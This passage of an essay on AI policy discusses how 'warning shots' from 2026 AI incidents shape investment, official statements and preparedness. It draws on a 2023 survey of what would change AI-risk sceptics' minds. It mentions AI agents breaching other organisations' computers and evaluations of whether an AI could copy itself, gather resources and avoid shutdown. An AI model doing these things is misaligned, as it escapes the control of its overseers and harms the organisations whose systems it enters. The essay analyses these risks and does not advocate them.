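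A warning shot can also lead people to invest more in the technology. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans saw it as a sign that they were falling behind, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Trump's response to the AI incidents was somewhat similar. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a new group on AI. According to the Associated Press, Trump said the group would keep the United States dominant in the field. Britain's plan to defend its computers with AI agents is a milder example. It may well be sensible, but it increases demand for the same kind of system.

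Official statements could also be read in more than one way. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that America's National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House repeated its assessment that the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and has to begin before the danger is widespread, but a company that wanted to wait could cite the White House's statement as a reason.

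Many people who disagree about warning shots agree that preparation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the September 11 attacks the United States invaded Iraq, a largely unrelated country, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. They want governments to have people ready to use an AI disaster to stop work on superintelligence. The invasion of Iraq also shows that a prepared response can be wrong.

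Congress has begun to prepare for AI incidents in a modest way. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members that plans to assess the causes of such incidents quickly and advise on the response. If the group had existed in July, someone might have noticed sooner that a bill about rogue AI did not cover incidents that begin in tests.

### What sceptics said would change their minds

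In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its views much after long discussion.

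The sceptics said their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. This was the strongest evidence they identified. A series of worsening incidents that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25%.

So a test result would have persuaded these sceptics more than a disaster, which is a good argument for paying evaluators instead of waiting for harm. A disaster would have changed their views only slightly, perhaps because they expected it to provoke precautions strong enough to reduce the later risk. That would be a reasonable correction for sleepwalk bias.

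By these standards, the breaches of 2026 should have changed few sceptics' minds. The damage was far below $10 billion. An agent that gets into another organisation's computers has met part of the condition about escaping control, but it hasn't shown that it could support itself and resist a determined effort to shut it down. The answers also came from a small group three years before the breaches, and some of its members may think differently now.

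The sceptics could support more spending without changing their estimate. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 0.12% chance of it would mean nearly ten million expected deaths. They might still object that nobody knows how to reduce such a small probability, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.
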